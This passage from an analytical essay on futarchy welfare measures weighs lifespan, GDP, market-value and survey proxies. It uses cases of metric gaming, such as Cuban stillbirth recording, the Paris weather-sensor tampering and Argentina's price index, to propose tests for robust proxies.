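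In runs of 100 rounds, moderate competition served the goal best. People made little effort when few of them were at risk of losing. When 90% were at risk, many gave up, especially those who worked mainly for the goal, even if they were talented. Some losers contributed more to the goal than many winners.

These people cared only about winning. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, also ran 10,000 rounds with people who cared about both winning and the goal. Their methods drifted towards the proxy but stopped before they served only the proxy. The stopping point depended mainly on how well the proxy captured the goal and how much people cared about the goal. More intense competition mostly made them reach that point sooner.

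This is less encouraging than the model of the regional official, where lower stakes reduce faking permanently. If Braganza is right, lowering the stakes may reduce faking only temporarily, unless the government also improves the proxy or recruits people who care about more than the score. The evidence is a simulation with invented numbers, and ministries don't reproduce the way laboratories do. But governments do copy programmes that score well elsewhere, which could have a similar effect.

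Braganza found that methods ended up about twice as far from the proxy when people could choose their methods as well as their effort. Giving professionals more discretion might therefore help, provided they care about the goal, although it would also give dishonest ones more opportunity to cheat. He also suggests partial lotteries. If a ministry chose at random among all the proposals above a reasonable standard, applicants would gain much less by faking a slightly higher score.

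### Six tests for a proxy

These arguments suggest six tests for any proposed proxy. Someone who wants to game a measure needs only one easy way to do it, so a proxy that badly fails one test may be insecure even if it passes the other five.

The designer should find the party with the most at stake in a decision and compare what it would have to spend to change that decision with what it would gain. Altering 1% of the records means changing 100 in a sample of 10,000 households, but 100,000 in a register of 10 million. When the government rewards improvement, the designer should also ask how easily someone could lower the starting figure. Campbell mentions rumours that some American education programmes gave pupils the first test in a way that kept their scores low.

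Using more independent instruments makes tampering harder. If the government takes the median of five agencies' figures, someone who controls two of the agencies can push the result no higher than the highest of the three honest readings, but someone who controls three can set it to any value. This protection depends on the agencies having no weakness in common. If they all buy their data from one contractor, bribing that contractor is enough. Using different indicators of the same aspect of welfare may also help, since faking all of them consistently is harder, though Campbell noted that not everyone agreed.

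Gaming is more likely to be detected when there is another record to check against and someone who wants to check it. Police could hide complaints because nobody else had written them down. In an experiment in Texarkana in the United States, private contractors who were paid when pupils' test scores rose taught the pupils answers to questions on the final test, and an outside evaluator discovered it. In a later experiment in Seattle, the teachers' union kept watch. Unions, opposition parties and rival regions can make good auditors because they have their own reasons to look for cheating.

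Audits can't detect neglect, so the designer must also examine how closely a proxy is causally linked to welfare. Neth distinguishes proxies that cover part of what matters from proxies that are merely correlated with it. Freedom from pain is part of a good life on most views, whereas the number of bookshops in a town is at best a sign of one. A designer can test a proxy by imagining someone raising the figure in the easiest legal way and asking whether people would be better off. Designers often skip this question because another figure is already available. According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, people chose the h-index, which rates scientists by how often others cite their papers, largely because the data were available.

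The delay before the figure is known can be too short or too long. Braganza points out that if a proxy covers only a short period, competition will push people to sacrifice whatever shows up later. A company that reports its profits every quarter may cut research whose benefits are ten years away. But if the figure comes out after twenty years, the officials responsible will have retired, and anyone who wants to corrupt it will have had twenty years to prepare. Decision markets ease part of this problem by pricing the later figure today, but they can't stop someone from tampering with it when it comes out.

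The remaining question is who controls the definition. The Texarkana contractors argued in their defense that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, which they had delivered. Braganza adds that the people who design such measures have usually done well under the existing ones, so they have little reason to question them. An independent statistical office can protect the instruments and the reports, but it usually has to measure what the law requires. If a government stops counting people who have given up looking for work as unemployed, the official unemployment rate falls immediately, and every honest agency using that definition will report the lower figure.

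## Can lifespan and other physical measures stand in for welfare?

In a 2005 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, *What a Futarchy should maximize*, Peter McCluskey proposed that a futarchy should maximise life expectancy. He called the choice of a welfare measure the weakest part of the argument for futarchy. He thought that even a futarchy that maximised GDP would probably do better than a democracy in which demagogues mislead voters about facts. But he expected GDP's obvious flaws, such as favouring Microsoft's commercial software over free alternatives, to put people off. Life expectancy seemed easier to defend because it correlates fairly well with wealth, happiness and other things people value.

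He was less sure about equality, though he doubted that maximising lifespans would make a country less equal. That seems right, because an extra year counts the same whoever lives it, and poor people often die early from causes that are cheap to prevent.

McCluskey admitted that his measure would create pressure to keep brain-dead people's hearts beating and to restrict sports such as skiing and rock climbing, but he said existing governments may be just as biased. The first problem depends partly on whether the law counts brain death as death. If it does, keeping a brain-dead person on life support would not raise his measure. Life support would still raise it for patients who are permanently unconscious but legally alive.

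Suppose climbing kills one climber in 10,000 each year, and the average climber would otherwise live another 45 years. A ban would save an average of about 1.6 days of life per climber for each year of climbing, and the function would not count the lost enjoyment. Banning one sport would change national life expectancy too little for a decision market to detect, but a general law against dangerous leisure might have a large enough effect.

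### How statisticians calculate life expectancy

The usual figure, period life expectancy, comes from a single year's death rates. Statisticians work out what share of people at each age died that year, then imagine a group of newborns who face those rates throughout their lives. The average length of these imaginary lives is the country's life expectancy for that year.

Suppose the rates imply that 10% of newborns would die before 30, a third of those who reach 30 would die before 60, and everyone else would die before 90. Of 100 newborns, 10 die in the first period, 30 in the second and 60 in the third. If people die on average in the middle of each period, the 100 lives add up to

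10 × 15 + 30 × 45 + 60 × 75 = 6,000 years,

so life expectancy is 60. Real calculations work the same way, but usually with one-year age groups.

With this method, a country doesn't get a worse score just because it has many old people. But the result doesn't forecast how long today's newborns will live. A severe epidemic lowers life expectancy sharply, even though most of these children will never face such death rates again. A policy that stops teenagers from smoking will hardly change the figure for decades.

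### Counting health as well as years

Life expectancy counts a year in constant pain the same as a year in full health. Health-adjusted life expectancy corrects this by multiplying the years lived at each age by 1 minus a disability weight. The weight is 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as being dead.

In the example, the average newborn lives 28.5 years before age 30, 22.5 years between 30 and 60, and 9 years after 60. If the average disability weights for these periods are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, health-adjusted life expectancy is about 53.6 years. If a committee then lowers the last weight from 0.3 to 0.2, the figure rises to 54.5, although nobody's health has changed.

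So the weights require the same judgement that using life expectancy was meant to avoid. Researchers usually get them by asking people to compare health conditions, and the answers depend on whom they ask. People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than other people imagine they would.

The weights also affect whose life the optimiser will save. A year of life for someone with a weight of 0.3 counts as only 0.7 of a year, so if the optimiser must choose between her and a healthy person of the same age and can save only one of them, it will save the healthy person. Many people find this unjust. But health adjustment removes most of the incentive to keep unconscious patients alive, since their weight would be close to 1. It doesn't help the climbers, because enjoying a sport isn't part of health.

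### How to raise life expectancy by relabelling deaths

Life expectancy includes babies who die an hour after birth but not stillborn babies, so anyone who controls the records can easily inflate the figure by recording early deaths as stillbirths.

A country can raise its reported life expectancy by recording babies who die soon after birth as stillborn. If life expectancy is 78, a hypothetical group of 1,000 newborns lives 78,000 years in total. If doctors record three who died soon after birth as stillborn, the total hardly changes, but it is divided among 997 people instead of 1,000, so life expectancy rises to 78,000/997, or about 78.23. Saving all three babies would have produced the same gain of 0.23 years if they had gone on to live as long as everyone else. To gain as much by helping the old, the country would have to give about 16 people in every 1,000 an extra 15 years of life.

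In *Cuban infant mortality and longevity* (2018), Berdine, Geloso and Powell suspect that Cuban doctors record some early deaths as stillbirths because they face penalties for missing health targets. Late fetal deaths and deaths in the first week of life have many of the same causes, so the ratio of the former to the latter should stay within a certain range. They cite a study that found ratios between 1.04 and 3.03 in other countries, but about 6 in Cuba.

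A ratio of 6 means that one in seven of these deaths is recorded as the death of a live-born baby. If Cuba's true ratio were 3.03, the share would be about one in four, and if it were 1.04, about half. On this basis, the study estimated Cuba's infant mortality at 7.45 to 11.16 per 1,000 births, compared with an official rate of 5.79. By the arithmetic above, the correction would lower life expectancy by roughly 0.1 to 0.4 years.

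Adjusting for possible manipulation wouldn't change Cuba's standing much. Its health indicators are excellent by global standards even after such adjustments, according to a published reply, *The virtues of repression*. The critics Geloso, Berdine and Powell (2020) accept this, writing in *Making sense of dictatorships and health outcomes* that Cuba's adjusted results still surpass those of advanced economies.

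Econlib's *about that cuban life expectancy* also quotes a concern about how Cuba achieved these results. According to the quoted passage, Cuba spends 11.1% of its GDP on health care, and a planned economy can put more into health than people would choose, at the expense of other things they want more. Auditing death certificates would not detect this kind of neglect.

An unusual ratio is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove fraud, because countries define fetal deaths differently. *Recalculation of the late fetal death rate in Mexico, 2013–2023* (Lara Lona, Buekens and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mexico's official figures include fetal deaths at every stage of pregnancy, contrary to international standards. Including terminations would have raised Italy's fetal death rate in 2004 from 5.4 to 6.9 per 1,000, according to *Gestational Age Patterns of Fetal and Neonatal Mortality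 in Europe*.

Abortions can also lower infant mortality, even when every death is recorded correctly. *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries* reports that over 99% of pregnant women in Cuba have a scan of the fetus's heart, and that many end the pregnancy if the scan reveals a serious defect. People disagree about whether lowering the death rate this way improves welfare.

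Statisticians can use such ratios as a routine check. *Measuring stillbirth and perinatal mortality rates through household surveys* treats a ratio of stillbirths to first-week deaths between 1.0 and 1.9 as plausible, and one below 0.5 or at least 2.4 as improbable. A government could apply the same check to each hospital. It would catch doctors who move deaths from one category to the other, but not those who leave both the birth and the death out of the records.

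Omissions can be larger than any alleged in Cuba. In one Vietnamese province, official statistics for 2005 included 70 deaths in the first month of life, or 4.2 per 1,000 births. *Unreported births and deaths, a severe obstacle for improved neonatal survival* found 284, or 16 per 1,000. No source was complete, since 57 of the deaths appeared only in hospital records and another 54 emerged only in interviews with village health workers.

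An error of this size adds about 0.9 years to recorded life expectancy, so the recorded figure would fall by that much if the province began recording every death. Traders would foresee the fall, and a futarchy that maximised the recorded figure would reject the reform. To avoid this, the function could use estimates that statisticians have corrected for missing deaths, or the agency could publish the old and new series side by side for some years.

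### The Paris temperature sensor

A case in Paris in April 2026 suggests that automatic instruments may be easier to fool than death records, though a designer might prefer them because death records depend on people. Polymarket took bets on the city's highest temperature each day and settled them with readings from a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service.

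At about 7 p.m. on 6 April, the temperature reading there suddenly rose by about 4°C, then fell back. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that one user won $14,000 by betting that the day would reach such a temperature, and another won $20,000 after a second jump on 15 April. The two wins total about $34,000, though CzechCrunch's *Sázkaři na Polymarketu zřejmě vzali fén a zmanipulovali pařížský teploměr* also mentions an estimate of more than $37,000.

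The second jump was especially odd. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity plunged. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, no other station in the area recorded the jump, and one trader turned a $119 stake into a $21,398 profit. Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* dates the second jump to 19 April, but the other reports agree on 15 April. He may have confused the date of the jump with the day Polymarket began using another station.

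Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that this can bring up to seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine under French law. Weather enthusiasts speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed this. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, quoted in DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, said that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough. The station stood close to a public road.

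The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May. On 16 July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, mainly for promoting unlicensed gambling. Its statement, *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), mentions the weather bets among those that appeared rigged, but says only that someone may have hacked the sensors. Polymarket responded that it was talking to the prosecutors, and by late August it was contesting the block (Boursorama, *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique*, 2026).

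Polymarket did not cancel the bets or refund anyone. It switched to a station at Le Bourget airport, which CzechCrunch describes as better protected. Critics objected that the bets still relied on a single data provider.

Using the median of several stations would have helped more. Suppose three stations peak at 18.5, 18.8 and 19.0°C, and someone heats the middle one to 21.9°C. The average of the three peaks rises by about a degree, but the median rises only to 19.0°C. To push the median higher, they would have to heat two stations on the same day. The 0.2°C rise would still decide a bet on whether the day reached 19°C. Hanson's welfare asset is safer in this respect because it pays in proportion to the score, so a small error changes the payout only slightly.

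The designer's choice of statistic also matters. A 5-degree error that lasts 12 minutes can raise a day's maximum by several degrees, but raises the average by only about 0.04 degrees. Neither precaution would stop someone who could edit Météo-France's central records.

A delay before payment would have given people time to compare stations. But CzechCrunch reports that members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, first blamed the April 6 jump on a faulty sensor or perhaps an evening storm, and became suspicious when it happened again. Someone who needed to corrupt a welfare figure only once might therefore escape notice.

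### Population, food, height and energy

Designers could use other physical measures besides lifespan, but each is easy to raise in ways that don't help people:

| Measure | What it can indicate | How to raise it without helping people |
|---|---|---|
| Population | How many people a country supports | Ban contraception |
| Calories per person | Whether there is enough food | Produce food that nobody eats |
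| Average adult height | Nutrition and disease in childhood | Give healthy children growth hormone |
| Energy use | Heating, transport and industry | Heat empty buildings |

Population is a total and life expectancy is an average, so they can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy leads to 10 million people who live to 80, and another to 11 million who live to 79. The average is higher under the first policy, but the total number of years lived is higher under the second, at 869 million rather than 800 million. A function that used total years lived would even rank 20 million people who died at 41 above 10 million who lived to 80. Parfit called an extreme version of this result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

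A government that maximised average lifespan would have a reason to keep out some immigrants who would live longer by moving there. Suppose a woman moves from a country where she would have died at 60 to one where people live to 80 on average, and she lives to 70. She gains ten years but lowers her new country's average. Period life expectancy also stays the same if people stop having children, so a government can't use it to judge whether the species will survive.

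Averages of physical measures can hide inequality. A country that averages 2,500 calories per person may feed everyone adequately, or half its people may get 3,500 and the other half 1,500. The share of people who get too little to eat is a better measure, because giving more food to someone who already has enough doesn't improve it.

Height is a useful check on such figures because poor nutrition and repeated illness stunt children's growth, and anyone with a tape measure can repeat the measurement. But genes also affect height, and once children are healthy and well fed, making them taller does little good. Average adult height takes about twenty years to reflect a change in how children live.

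Energy use responds much faster and is expensive to inflate, because someone has to pay for the fuel. In a country of 10 million people who each use 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, wasting enough to raise the total by 1% would cost about $50 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An industry that stood to gain billions from a policy might pay that. A function that rewarded energy use would also penalise better insulation, which lets people live in the same comfort with less energy. Satellite images of lights at night have a similar weakness.

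### Applying the six tests

Life expectancy is fairly hard to game because even a small rise requires many false records. In a country with 700,000 births a year and a life expectancy of 78, raising the figure by 0.1 years would require relabelling about 900 infant deaths. If four in every 1,000 babies die, that is almost a third of all infant deaths, and many doctors would have to take part. Getting the same rise by hiding the deaths of 80-year-olds, who might otherwise have lived nine more years, would take nearly nine times as many false records. Auditors should therefore spend far more effort on each infant death than on each death in old age.

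Most deaths also leave independent records with hospitals, registrars, undertakers and banks. Heirs and life insurers usually want the date to be right, though relatives who keep collecting a dead person's pension do not. But a baby who lives for an hour has no estate or pension, and perhaps only the parents and a few hospital staff know it was born alive. This is another reason to protect infant records first, for example by letting parents see and dispute what the doctor wrote.

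Lifespan has a strong causal link to welfare but captures only part of it. On most theories of well-being, a person has to be alive to benefit from anything, and many things that lengthen life, such as clean water and vaccines, also make it better. But much of what a rich country's government does has little effect on how long people live, and a government that judged libraries, parks and schools only by the years of life they added would close most of them.

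Life expectancy figures are published every year, which leaves little time to corrupt any one figure, but the benefits of many health policies take decades to show up in them.

The definition is the weakest point, because life expectancy depends on what counts as a live birth and as a death, and the health-adjusted version also depends on hundreds of disability weights. A government could adopt international definitions of birth and death and have outsiders check that its hospitals follow them. The weights would be harder to settle this way, because people disagree about how bad deafness is compared with chronic back pain, and a government could always find a respectable panel whose weights improved its score.

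## Can income and market prices stand in for welfare?

Governments already publish GDP every quarter and treat growth as good news, so a designer could start with GDP as the measure of welfare. Hanson points out that most economists who study growth presume a policy is good if it causes a lasting rise in GDP. He argues that anyone who would recommend a policy because a statistical study predicts higher GDP should accept the same prediction from a betting market, since traders can read the study too. He thinks a country that always chose the best policies for raising average future GDP would probably be much richer and happier within a few decades.

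### From GDP to GDP+

Hanson's simplest version of GDP+ takes the square root of GDP in each period and averages the results over the indefinite future, discounting later periods by a few percent a year. The square root makes extra output count for less in a richer country. Raising GDP from 100 to 121 moves the root from 10 to 11, but a country that starts at 400 has to reach 441 for the same gain.

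This version ignores who gets the income, so Hanson also suggests adding the square roots for separate groups, such as regions or income brackets. If a poor region produces 100 and a rich one 900, an extra 50 adds about 2.2 points in the poor region and 0.8 in the rich one. But whoever draws the boundaries can change the score. Splitting the rich region into halves that produce 450 each raises its contribution from 30 to about 42.4, although nobody is better off. The designer could instead multiply each group's population by the square root of its income per person. An even split would then change nothing, but merging a rich region with a poor one would raise the score, so the law would have to fix the groups in advance.

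Groups can also have different weights, which Hanson notes could amount to affirmative action or discrimination. He imagines a function that gives people anywhere in the world a 10% weight, and allies and possible future children 50%.

All these versions omit what GDP omits. GDP includes a nurse's overtime pay but not the free evening she gives up. If two neighbours look after their own children, their work adds nothing to GDP, but if they pay each other to look after the other's children, both wages count. When a company fells a forest, the timber adds to GDP and statisticians subtract nothing for the lost trees. Hanson would add measures of such things, and economists have already developed many on modest budgets. Somebody still has to decide how many dollars an hour of leisure or a year of life is worth.

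### Converting lives into consumption

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, derive these exchange rates from a thought experiment. Someone is about to live a whole life as a random person in some country, without knowing how rich she will be, how much she will work, or how long she will live. λ is the fraction of American consumption that would make a random life in the United States equally attractive to her. If λ is 0.5, living in the country is as good as living in a United States where everyone consumes half as much.

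In the simplest case, with no discounting or growth,

log λ = u(e − e₀)/e₀ + (log c − log c₀) + (v(ℓ) − v(ℓ₀)) − (σ² − σ₀²)/2.

The subscript 0 marks the American values, and the other symbols have these meanings:

- e is life expectancy, and u is the value of a typical year of life in the country.
- c is average yearly consumption, including what the government provides. With logarithms, a 1% rise counts the same for everyone, so an extra dollar counts ten times as much for someone who consumes a tenth as much.
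- ℓ is the share of waking time that people don't spend working for an income, and v(ℓ) is its value.
- σ² is the variance of log consumption, which is larger when people consume less equally.

The value of a year, u, equals ū + log c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2. The constant ū sets how much being alive is worth, and Jones and Klenow choose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. A survey they cite recommends values between $5.5 million and $7.5 million. A year of American life would count for over a third more at the top of that range than at the bottom.

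For their main results they use household surveys and a fuller version of the formula, which starts from income. French income per person in 2005 was 67.2% of the American level. They then adjust for five differences:

| | France | United States | Effect on France's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 80.1 years | 77.4 years | × 1.17 |
| Share of income consumed | 79% | 90% | × 0.86 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 | × 1.09 |
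| Spread of log consumption | 0.42 | 0.54 | × 1.11 |
| Spread of hours worked | 747 | 1,091 | × 1.13 |

Multiplying these together raises France from 67.2% to 91.8%. It lowers Russia from 37.0% to 20.7%, mainly because life expectancy there was only 67.

Across the 13 countries with surveys, the correlation between income and λ is 0.98, yet the median gap between them is about 35%. The correlation can be this high despite such gaps because income in the richest country is more than 64 times that in the poorest. It is therefore little evidence that GDP is a good guide for choosing between policies that each change welfare by a percent or two.

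Jones and Klenow acknowledge that they apply one set of preferences to every country and leave out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. Their treatment of leisure is also a problem for a government. They value all time outside paid work equally, so an hour of scrubbing floors at home counts as much as an hour of fishing, and a man who has lost his job gets the maximum score for leisure. The formula includes his lower consumption but not his distress at being out of work.

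The formula also treats early death as a smaller loss in poor countries, because u is small there. Life expectancy was lower in Malawi (about 50) than in South Africa (about 61), but short lives lower Malawi's score by only about 32%, compared with about 43% for South Africa. Jones and Klenow say this seems extreme. Valuing every lost year at the American rate makes poor countries look much worse off. A government that applied the original formula region by region would have a reason to build its hospitals where people were rich, so it should value a year of life equally for everyone.

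### Checking growth figures from space

These measures all depend on figures that governments produce about themselves. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) tests such figures against satellite records of light at night. Places usually become brighter as their economies grow, and a government can't edit a foreign satellite's records.

Martinez uses data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and Freedom House's index of political freedom. For each level of freedom, he estimates the percentage increase in reported GDP that goes with a 1% increase in night light. If autocracies and democracies report honestly, and light follows output in the same way in both, these estimates should match. He finds that the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies, and estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman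 Institute's summary of the paper gives the example of true growth of 2% being reported as 2.7%. After 20 years at those rates, the reported economy would be about 15% larger than the real one.

Martinez finds that the gap persists when he accounts for many other differences between autocracies and democracies, including the structure of their economies. It is also larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face weaker constraints. He adds in *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (Harris School of Public Policy, 2022) that the excess growth appears in public investment and government consumption, which no outsider can check, but not in foreign trade, which trading partners also record. Any explanation other than exaggeration would have to account for this pattern too.

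The figure of 35% is less certain. *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (Gibson, 2020) criticises the older satellite images, the kind Martinez uses, for blurring, poor calibration and a ceiling on the brightness they can record. Newer images predict differences in GDP between European regions much better. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) finds that the link between light and GDP varies with the place, the period and the satellite, and is far weaker for changes over time than for differences between places. In the United States, light has been declining while GDP grows.

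This is partly because the satellites often pass at 1.30 or 3 a.m., when busy restaurants have closed. They mostly detect newly lit areas, such as suburbs with street lamps, and a lit area rarely goes dark again. Gibson and colleagues study counties and districts and don't test Martinez's national estimates. Still, if growth in autocracies came more from activities that emit little light at night, part of his gap could appear even if governments reported honestly. Berliant and Weiss had already criticised the model behind such work in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2013) and proposed one that can include prices, which could matter because people may leave more lamps on when electricity gets cheaper.

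Night light works best as a check outside the welfare function, since a government rewarded for brightness could install street lamps along empty roads.

### Argentina's price index

Elections don't guarantee honest figures either. In early 2007 Argentina's elected government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. For several years afterwards INDEC reported inflation of around 10% a year, while most independent estimates were above 20%. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that they rose by about 20% a year between 2007 and 2011, compared with an official rate of about 8%.

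A false price index distorts many other figures. Statisticians calculate real growth by adjusting growth in spending for inflation. If spending rises by 25% and prices by 20%, the economy has grown by about 4%. If the official index shows only 8% inflation, the economy appears to have grown by nearly 16%. Argentina's growth figures weren't this wrong, because GDP draws on other price indices too. The false index also made the poverty line too low and reduced what the government owed on inflation-linked bonds.

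Argentina's government fined private firms that published their own estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over its data. INDEC launched a new national index in early 2014, but there was no credible one until 2016, after a change of government. Prices on the shops' websites had revealed the problem years earlier, but the official figures still determined payments on the bonds. An independent check therefore protects a welfare function only if the law specifies what happens when the check and the official figure disagree.

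### A country as an apartment complex

Hanson's *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* describes a measure that relies much less on government statisticians. The country would make every citizenship tradeable, then add up the total value of its citizenships, its real estate, and any other national assets with market prices. He calls this option simple, if radical. In polls he ran, it came second to letting an elected legislature define welfare.

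A country with 10 million citizenships worth $200,000 each, $3 trillion of real estate and $1 trillion of other assets would score $6 trillion. If a law made the air cleaner and buyers paid 1% more for citizenship as a result, the score would rise by $20 billion, even though clean air is not a term in the function. Safety, good schools and fair courts would count in the same way if buyers noticed and valued them. Prices also reflect what people expect, so a policy that will ruin the country in twenty years should lower the score today. Traders who judge this badly lose their own money, so they have more reason to be careful than a committee does.

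But prices give more weight to the wishes of the rich, as any measure based on willingness to pay does. They also depend mainly on people who are close to buying or selling. If a government closed village schools that nine million residents value highly, the price of a citizenship would hardly move as long as none of those residents would leave over it and foreign buyers didn't care.

Thin trading is another weakness. If one citizenship in 200 changes hands each year, about 200 are sold each working day. Someone who bought every one for a week at $2,000 above the usual price would overpay by $2 million and raise the country's score by $20 billion. The cost would be higher in practice, because a better price attracts sellers. But few people would leave their home country for an extra $2,000, so far fewer sellers would appear than in a market for company shares. Averaging prices over a year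 would raise the overpayment to $100 million, which an industry with billions at stake might still pay.

Hanson himself says that the nation would act like an apartment complex, maximising the rent it can charge minus its expenses. A good landlord repairs the roof because tenants will pay for it, but may also prefer to keep homes scarce. If 4 million homes are worth $500,000 each, their total value is $2 trillion. If allowing another million homes cut the average price to $380,000, the total would fall to $1.9 trillion, so the government would have a reason to refuse permission. It would also prefer residents who pay more tax than they cost, which would be bad for people with severe disabilities. Competition for residents would only partly restrain such a government, because moving abroad means leaving family, friends and often a language.

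### The Optimism trial

Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes how the organisation, which runs blockchain networks, let a decision market allocate grants in 2025 using a simpler measure based on market prices. The measure was total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of the assets people have deposited with a project, counted here on a group of related blockchains called the Superchain. Traders used play money to forecast how much each of 22 projects would increase its TVL over 84 days if it received a grant. The five projects with the highest forecasts each got 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. A council also chose five projects from the same list.

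The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, leaving 430 forecasters. The market and the council agreed on two projects. By June the market's selection had gained about $32.5 million more TVL than the council's, mostly because of one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth. The market also chose the worst-performing project on either list. Only three projects were unique to each list, too few to show which method is better. A commenter speaking for council members objected that they had received little more than names on a spreadsheet. Optimism replied that the council was free to run its usual process.

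The forecasts were far too high. They implied a gain of about $239 million for the five winners, but the same commenter says the winners gained about $31 million. Optimism suggests that traders had no reason to avoid inflated forecasts because they were using play money, and that some may have bid up projects to help them win grants. It recommends using real money in future trials.

The measure itself missed a lot. Traders expected Rocket Pool to gain the most, $59 million, but its TVL on the Superchain stayed at zero. Rocket Pool was trying to get people to use its token on these networks, but the measure counted deposits in Rocket Pool itself, and people seem to have confused the two. TVL also changes with asset prices. If a project holds 10,000 units of a currency and the price rises from $2,000 to $2,600, its TVL grows by $6 million without any new deposits.

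A rise in total value locked (TVL) after a grant doesn't show that the grant caused it. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compares projects just above and below the cutoff for a grant. Funded projects appeared to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for earlier growth. Optimism planned to look at revenue and whether users stayed, which would better indicate whether the projects were useful to anyone.

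Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) reports that a script read a profit of 790% as 7.9, and the organisers had to correct the rankings for the forecasting prizes. If the same mistake occurred in a national welfare measure, correcting it would change what everyone who had traded on the figure was owed.

### Output without labour

GDP has tracked household welfare partly because most households earn their living by working. If AI systems did most of the work, a country could produce far more while many households lost their income. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes this as production separating from human labour, so that wages no longer reliably give people a share of what the economy produces.

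Suppose a country has ten households that each earn and consume 50, for a GDP of 500. Automation then doubles GDP to 1,000, but the household that owns the machines gets 910 and the other nine get 10 each. The square root of GDP rises by 41%. By the logarithmic method that Jones and Klenow use, the new distribution of consumption is only as good as everyone consuming about 16. They would also count the end of work as a benefit, but on their American figures this would raise the 16 by about half at most, to roughly 24, which is still less than half the original 50. Hanson's market value measure might rise with GDP, because the machines and the company that owns them would be worth more.

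The harm comes from how the country shares its output. If the government taxed the owner's income at 45% and divided the money equally among all ten households, the other nine would have about 51 each and the owner about 541. Everyone would be richer than before. Unlike a GDP target, a function that uses logarithms or separate groups gives the government a reason to do this.

Ruan describes other ways that income and prices can diverge from welfare, which sharing income would not fix. The price of a digital service can fall almost to zero while its benefit remains large. For example, if free software replaced a $300 legal consultation, spending would fall even though the client was better off. AI systems can also create or intensify the wants they satisfy, which makes willingness to pay poor evidence of welfare. Work also gives people status, company and bargaining power, so a household that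 loses its work may lose something important even if it has the same income and more free time.

Ruan's argument is conceptual and contains no estimates of its own, and the research it surveys is mixed. Korinek and Suh (2024) describe scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to highly general AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that workers adopted chatbots quickly, with small effects on earnings and hours in the first years, but these early results are weak evidence about the effects of systems that could do most jobs. Publishing median household consumption alongside GDP, and giving the function some way to respond if they diverge, is enough even if the designer doesn't know which scenario will happen.

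### Applying the six tests

| Test | GDP | National market value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of changing the figure | High for a company, low for the statistics office | Low if few citizenships change hands |
| Independent instruments | Separate accounts of output, income and spending | Many traders, but often one price |
| Detection | Good for trade, poor for public services | Good if all trades are public |
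| Causal link to welfare | Partial, and weaker if wages disappear | Partial, and stronger for the rich |
| Delay | Months, with later revisions | Almost none |
| Control of the definition | International rules, with many choices left open | Who may buy, and which debts count |

In a country with a GDP of $500 billion, a company using fake sales to raise real GDP by 1% would have to invent $5 billion of output, and might have to pay tax on it. A statistician could get the same result by understating inflation by about one percentage point. Comparing the accounts of output, income and spending makes sales harder to fake, but doesn't help if all three rely on the same false price index. The country also needs a separate source of price data, such as supermarket websites.

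Public services are harder to check. Few have a market price, so statisticians often value them at cost, and a ministry can raise GDP by hiring people who produce nothing. Martinez also found signs of exaggeration in this part of GDP. Counting operations performed or lessons taught would be better, although officials can inflate those numbers too.

The short delay in market value gives a government quick feedback, but it also lets someone profit from moving the price for a few days. A government could also game the measure itself unless the function subtracts public debt. It could borrow $100 billion and attach a $10,000 payment to each of its 10 million citizenships. Buyers who expected higher taxes later would pay less than $10,000 extra, but those who didn't would pay the full amount, and the borrowing would raise the country's score.

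## Can people's own reports stand in for welfare?

Anyone who builds a welfare measure from lifespan and income has to decide how much an hour of leisure or a year of pain is worth. A survey can leave that judgement to people themselves by asking how their lives are going. A bad back or a noisy street should lower their rating even if no official thought to include it in a measure.

### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

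Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how officials can use such evidence to compare policies. A one-point rise for one person for one year is one WELLBY, so someone who goes from 6 to 7 for three years gains three WELLBYs.

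HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* also recommends a range of prices for a WELLBY, with a central value of £13,000. The lower end is roughly consistent with the value the Treasury already gives a quality-adjusted life year, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for more satisfaction. Using one price for everyone means that rich people's satisfaction doesn't count for more just because they can pay more. It also treats a rise in satisfaction from 8 to 9 as being as good as a rise from 2 to 3.

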